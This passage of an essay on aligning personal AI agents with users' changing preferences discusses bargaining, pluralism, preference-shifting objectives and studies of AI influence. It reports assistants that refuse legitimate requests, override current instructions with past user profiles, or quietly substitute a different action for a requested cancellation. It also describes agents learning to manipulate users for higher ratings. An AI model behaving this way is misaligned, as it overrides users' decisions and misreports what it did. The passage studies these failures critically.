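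Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use an example with this structure as an objection, because the answer shouldn't depend on how the decisions are grouped. Adding up scores gives the same answer for any grouping, as long as the decisions don't affect each other. They also point out that the product can be as high for a coin toss between two extremes as for an even split. Ruth would surely care whether she spent half of every weekend with her family or tossed a coin each Friday for the whole weekend. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of a weighted sum. For a personal agent, though, a week's calendar is a fairly natural group of decisions, and Ruth herself would probably make the trades it allows.

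Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups of delegates, representing cost, rest and family, rank three flights. The delegates for cost rank them A, B, C; those for rest rank them B, C, A; and those for family rank them C, A, B. Two groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An agent that compared the flights two at a time could keep changing the booking.

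Voting also doesn't always find a compromise. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes experiments with "Nash voting", which is a different method from Nash bargaining. In a version of the trolley problem with a middle option, the vote almost never chose that option and instead went to the top choice of whichever theory had slightly more weight. Compromises appeared when the researchers trained each voter without information about which opponent it would face. None of this work tested a parliament on a real user's concerns, so the case for using one in a personal agent rests on examples like Kira's dinner.

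### Several answers for one user

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines three ways that AI systems meant to reflect many people's values can handle disagreement.

| Kind of pluralism | What the system does | What it would mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives the whole range of reasonable answers | Shows her the case for each of the three workshop plans |
| Steerable | Reflects a chosen perspective faithfully | Plans the trip according to her own values |
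| Distributional | Gives answers in the same proportions as a population | Varies its bookings in the same proportions as her past choices |

Distributional pluralism makes sense for simulating an opinion poll, but seldom for acting on one person's behalf. Ruth took the evening flight on four of her last five work trips. An agent that matched this distribution would book the early flight at random on one trip in five, ignoring the reasons her choices varied.

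*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalization as steerable pluralism, which fits an agent that knows what its user wants. Steerable pluralism helps less with the workshop and the play, because Ruth has two perspectives and the agent needs to know which one to follow. Overton pluralism works better while she is still deciding, as long as the agent includes plans she wouldn't have thought of and leaves out those that nobody in her position would consider. But Ruth can't both attend the workshop and skip it, so her agent has to act on a single answer once she has decided or the last seat home is about to sell.

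## Preferences that change, and agents that change them

An agent that works out in October what Ruth wants may be wrong by spring. At least four kinds of change could explain why she has mostly taken evening flights for work since March.

| Kind of change | What might have happened | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| New circumstances | Her employer started paying for hotels. | She returns to early flights if it stops paying. |
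| Learning | She found that she presents better after a night in Chicago. | She takes evening flights before presentations and early ones before routine meetings. |
| Drift | She has slowly come to hate getting up at four. | She avoids early starts at weekends too. |
| Influence by the agent | It began listing evening flights first. | She may pick early flights again if it shuffles the list. |

New circumstances can leave her tastes unchanged. She may always have preferred an early flight unless somebody else paid for the hotel, and a record that included this condition would still be correct. Learning changes her beliefs but not necessarily what she cares about. These kinds of change can also overlap. If her agent tells her something true about sleep and she changes her mind, she has learned something and the agent has influenced her.

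A log of her bookings can't separate these explanations, because all four predict evening flights since March. Influence is especially hard to find in a log because it depends on a comparison with something that didn't happen. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define it as a difference between how a person's preferences develop with the agent and how they would have developed if it had done nothing:

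P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

Here θ₀, θ₁ and so on are the person's preferences at each step, π is the agent's policy, and π_noop is the policy of never acting. Ruth's log contains only the history with the agent. The agent could learn more by listing flights in random order for a while and seeing whether she still picks the evening one, or by asking her why she switched.

### When the agent prefers the old Ruth

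An agent can also hold on to a preference that its user has dropped. Agents tested on MemPABench often missed changes that users had explained in words. Even when an agent notices a new instruction, it can give more weight to the past. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) calls this "relational schema lock-in", in which an assistant lets its accumulated picture of the user override a current instruction without the user's permission.

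Yang collected 118 public reports of similar problems. In one report, a user asked for one last image prompt, and the assistant refused. It listed the pictures the user had tried to make that day, pointed out that several earlier attempts had also been "final", and concluded that the user was procrastinating.

In an experiment with 360 people, some assistants openly resisted an instruction to cancel something, while others wrote a letter suspending it instead. Open resistance made people less likely to finish the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction. When the assistant wrote a suspension letter, 75% of people sent it, including 11 who said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel. Substitution is more worrying in a personal agent because the task looks complete. If Ruth resigned from a committee and her agent wrote to ask for a leave of absence, she might not find out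 until the committee expected her back.

### Five months of shopping

In the basic assistance game, θ stood for what the user wants and never changed. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in a model they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. A DR-MDP has a whole family of reward functions, R_θ, and the user's current one can change along with the rest of the world:

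T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the situation becomes s′ and the user's reward function becomes θ′ when the agent takes action a in situation s and the user's reward function is θ. In the model, θ includes anything that affects the user's evaluations, such as beliefs and emotions. Because the probability depends on a, the agent can change how the user will judge its later actions.

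Suppose Ruth's agent buys her clothes. She is content with a few plain things, and each month with them is worth 5 to her. The agent could instead show her new fashions every few days. This annoys her at first, so the first month is worth only 3. From the second month on, she enjoys it, and each month is worth 8 by her new tastes. By her original tastes, each of these later months is worth only 1, because she now spends far more time and money on clothes.

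| Judged by | Left alone for five months | Nudged for five months |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the time | 5 × 5 = 25 | 3 + 4 × 8 = 35 |
| Her original tastes | 5 × 5 = 25 | 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 |
| Her new tastes | 5 × 2 = 10 | 6 + 4 × 8 = 38 |

The last row assumes that her new tastes would give 2 to a month without fashions and 6 to the first month with them.

An agent that maximizes her satisfaction as she reports it each month will nudge her, because nudging scores 35 and leaving her alone scores 25. If the agent goes by her original tastes instead, nudging scores only 7, so it will leave her alone. The first agent doesn't have to intend to manipulate her. If its training rewards high monthly ratings, it can learn that showing her fashions leads to higher ratings. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective.

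The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Over one month, nudging scores 3 against 5 for not nudging, but over two months it scores 11 against 10. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always choose to change the user if the changed user gives a higher average reward in the long run. Making agents short-sighted doesn't solve the problem, though. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system will use it even though a far-sighted one would avoid it.

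### The same numbers with a running group

Now suppose Ruth spends her free evenings on the sofa, which is worth 5 a month to her, and her agent could persuade her to join a running group. The first month leaves her sore and is worth 3. After that she loves it, and each month is worth 8. By her original tastes, each of these later months is worth 1, because she would rather have been on the sofa.

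An agent that follows her original tastes will leave her on the sofa, because that option scores 25 and the alternative scores 7. Most people would probably think the agent had failed her. The figures are the same as in the shopping example, where this objective seemed to protect her. Carroll and colleagues also argue, with their own examples, that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make an influence seem desirable or objectionable. The structure of the model may therefore not be enough to show which objective is correct.

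One relevant difference could be that Ruth had long wished she were the sort of person who runs but had never wished to care more about clothes. A preference about which preferences to have is called a meta-preference. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express meta-preferences directly. The motives of the agent or the company behind it might matter too, particularly if the company earns a fee on each dress.

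### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an agent could have when preferences change. The table applies each to the shopping example.

| Objective | Tastes that judge each month | The agent's choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has that month | Nudge, 35 to 25 | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Nudge, 38 to 25 | Ignores what she wanted beforehand |
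| Initial reward | Those she started with | Leave alone, 25 to 7 | Can lock in her old tastes |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the agent | Leave alone, 25 to 7 | Gives up on helping her improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has, provided the agent doesn't alter how they develop | Leave alone | May rule out nearly every useful action |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for one month only | Leave alone, 5 to 3 | Plans badly, and may still use clickbait |
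| Privileged reward | A set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All of them | Leave alone | Often permits only inaction |

An agent that maximizes its user's initial reward ignores later changes in the user, but it can still have reason to cause them. Carroll and colleagues show this with a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. The agent pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he is miserable by his new standards. If the developer had learned his preferences during a passing obsession, the agent would also try to restore the obsession whenever it faded.

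ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that the agent's policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the user could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, the agent picks one for which no alternative scores higher under one reward function without scoring lower under another. Finding Ruth the same coat for less money would probably pass. The fashions fail because they score 18 points lower than leaving her alone when judged by her original tastes, and the running group fails for the same reason.

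Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are very small and assume that the agent knows exactly how its user's preferences will develop. Real agents know less, so choosing an objective would be no easier for them. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people, without any theory of which tastes count, still help friends whose tastes are changing.

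### Which Ruth should decide

Philosophers have studied the same problem in people who choose for their own future selves. Richard Pettigrew argued in 2019 that a rational choice should reflect a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that an agent that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to past selves. In the paper's simulation, stronger anchoring to past preferences lowered people's utility, though an agent that updated quickly could offset some of the loss.

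One way to apply Pettigrew's idea to the shopping example is to judge each future by the tastes Ruth would have during it. If the agent leaves her alone, she keeps her original tastes and the total is 25. If it nudges her, and her original tastes have a weight of w, the total is 7w + 38(1 − w), which is higher than 25 whenever w is below about 0.42. The nudged Ruth has her original tastes in only one month out of five, so if every month counts equally, w is 0.2, the total is 31.8, and the agent nudges her. An agent can therefore make this method favor its actions by creating future selves who will approve of them, unless the tastes it instilled are given less weight. That would require knowing which tastes those were.

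L. A. Paul raised a different difficulty in 2014. Some experiences, such as having a child, are transformative, meaning that people can't know beforehand what the experience will be like and it may change their values. Before Ruth had children, she couldn't have worked out how much their bedtime would matter to her, and neither could her agent, even with a perfect record of her preferences. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover who they would become. A common reply is that Ruth could treat her future tastes as one more uncertainty and learn about them from other parents. Her agent could help with that, but if it plans her life around what she wants now, it may steer her away from experiences that would change her.

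People sometimes settle the question in advance with a Ulysses contract. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order to release him. Carroll and colleagues describe a modern version. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

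Ulysses knew that the song would distort his judgement and that the danger would pass within hours. Alice may be giving in to a craving, or her doctor may have told her that she can relax. Her agent could respond much more easily if she had originally specified how long the instruction lasted and how she could cancel it, perhaps by asking again the next morning. Through the contract, the user would also give the agent permission to put an earlier wish first, which was missing in Yang's cases of lock-in.

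### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that agents will influence their users and try to set limits on how. They start from three axioms:

- Preferences are layered. Momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and broad values exist together and can conflict.
- Preferences are dynamic. They change with age, circumstances and mood, and because of the choices people make.
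- Preferences are constructed through interaction with people, tools and questions.

In their model, the agent tries to improve its estimate of the user's well-being within five limits, which they call meta-preferences. The term here covers limits on how a system may change a person, including limits that person has not thought about.

| Meta-preference | What it asks of Ruth's agent |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Avoid setting her layers against each other, for instance by tempting her to spend while she is saving |
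| Reflective endorsement | Leave her broadly satisfied, at the end of a period, with how it went |
| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences from moving too far or too fast compared with a baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid adding to the factual errors behind her preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants |

The test of reflective endorsement is

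D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened during the period, θ_T is the user's preferences at the end of it, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. Dissatisfaction, D, is high if the user would, at the end of the period, prefer some readily available change to what happened. The test would rightly fail an agent that had filled Ruth's calendar with meetings if she had accepted each one but regretted the resulting schedule.

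The test has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because the agent can influence the user who judges the result, and a manipulated user may endorse that result. By the fifth month of fashions, Ruth would give the period 38 and the alternative 10, so the agent would pass easily.

Kanwal and Tran's best defence is that endorsement is only one of five limits. Bounded influence should catch a large change in her tastes even if she is happy with it, and epistemic integrity forbids misleading her. But an agent can steer its user with true statements alone. Kanwal and Tran also don't specify the baseline, measure of distance or maximum that a limit on influence needs. A maximum low enough to stop the fashions would probably stop the running too.

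### Asking again after revealing the influence

A stronger test would tell Ruth how the agent had influenced her before asking whether she approved. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came close to this. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored, then had 2,012 frequent readers choose one. Of the people using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. A "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the chatbot's figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

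Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group. Roughly six in seven of the persuaded people who had kept their book therefore still chose to keep it.

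This supports the objection, because the sponsored books were selected at random and most people still stood by their choice. It doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, since they may have had no strong preference among the books and found one they liked. Few people would bother to reconsider a choice worth about a dollar.

Disclosure can have more effect when it concerns a pattern of behaviour. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people to see how often they handed personal judgements and decisions to a language model. Many had not realised how much they did this and were dissatisfied when they saw the results. Ruth's agent could show her a yearly summary of what she now buys and how its suggestions have changed. She might dislike the overall pattern even if she was content with each purchase.

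### What experiments have measured

Salvi and colleagues measured a single choice. Other recent experiments, lasting from minutes to weeks, tested whether conversations with AI change people's preferences or values for longer.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to advise strangers on dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner didn't want to live. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary. The conversations moved people's priorities towards personal aims, especially achievement and power, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. By the next dilemma, later in the same session, the difference had almost disappeared.

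A shift that short could still do lasting damage to a user model. If Ruth's agent interviewed her about her values straight after discussing a job offer, it might store a passing emphasis on ambition as a settled value. The effects of deliberate persuasion may also last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot trying to change people's moral judgements affected those judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

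Repeated conversations can change whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study with OpenAI, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The table shows what share of them would choose to discuss personal matters with an AI, and what share with a human. These were separate questions, so the figures can add up to more than 100%.

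| Conversation topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% to 31.9% | 82.1% to 76.5% |

The researchers assigned topics at random, so the contrast with non-personal conversations is good evidence that the content caused the shift. However, fewer than 40% of those who enrolled were in the final sample, and the answers were about intentions, not behaviour. Some of the change may also have been learning. In the team's shorter experiments, after five minutes with an AI, people rated it as more supportive than they had expected. If they had underestimated the AI, their new preference was better informed, but the numbers could look the same if it had won them over with flattery.

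*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found signs of a less welcome change. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults had a short conversation every weekday with one of several versions of the same model. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a relationship with the user and others avoid one. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Yet these versions increased people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points, and sadness at parting from the model grew over the month. A month after a single conversation, people showed no such increase in intention.

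People therefore increasingly wanted something they enjoyed less and less. An agent that judged success by how often its user came back would count this as satisfaction. The month of use also did not detectably benefit participants' psychological or social health.

Two other studies followed people over repeated sessions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every experimental group came to feel closer to a chatbot and find it more useful, so familiarity alone may explain much of the increase. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect in its title after 12 sessions over three weeks.

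None of these experiments compared a user's preferences with and without a personal agent that books and buys things. In the study with the closest design, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. Most used them mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for 14 days became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day. They also spent more time with people, partly because they asked others for help with tasks they would have given to the AI. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they started using AI again.

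That study measured feelings and behaviour, but a company could use the same method for preferences. It could switch off an agent's suggestions for a random group of users for a month and compare their choices with those of other users. This would estimate what users would have wanted without the agent, which no individual user's log contains. The estimate would be only an average, so Ruth's agent would still have to ask her why she stopped taking the early flight.
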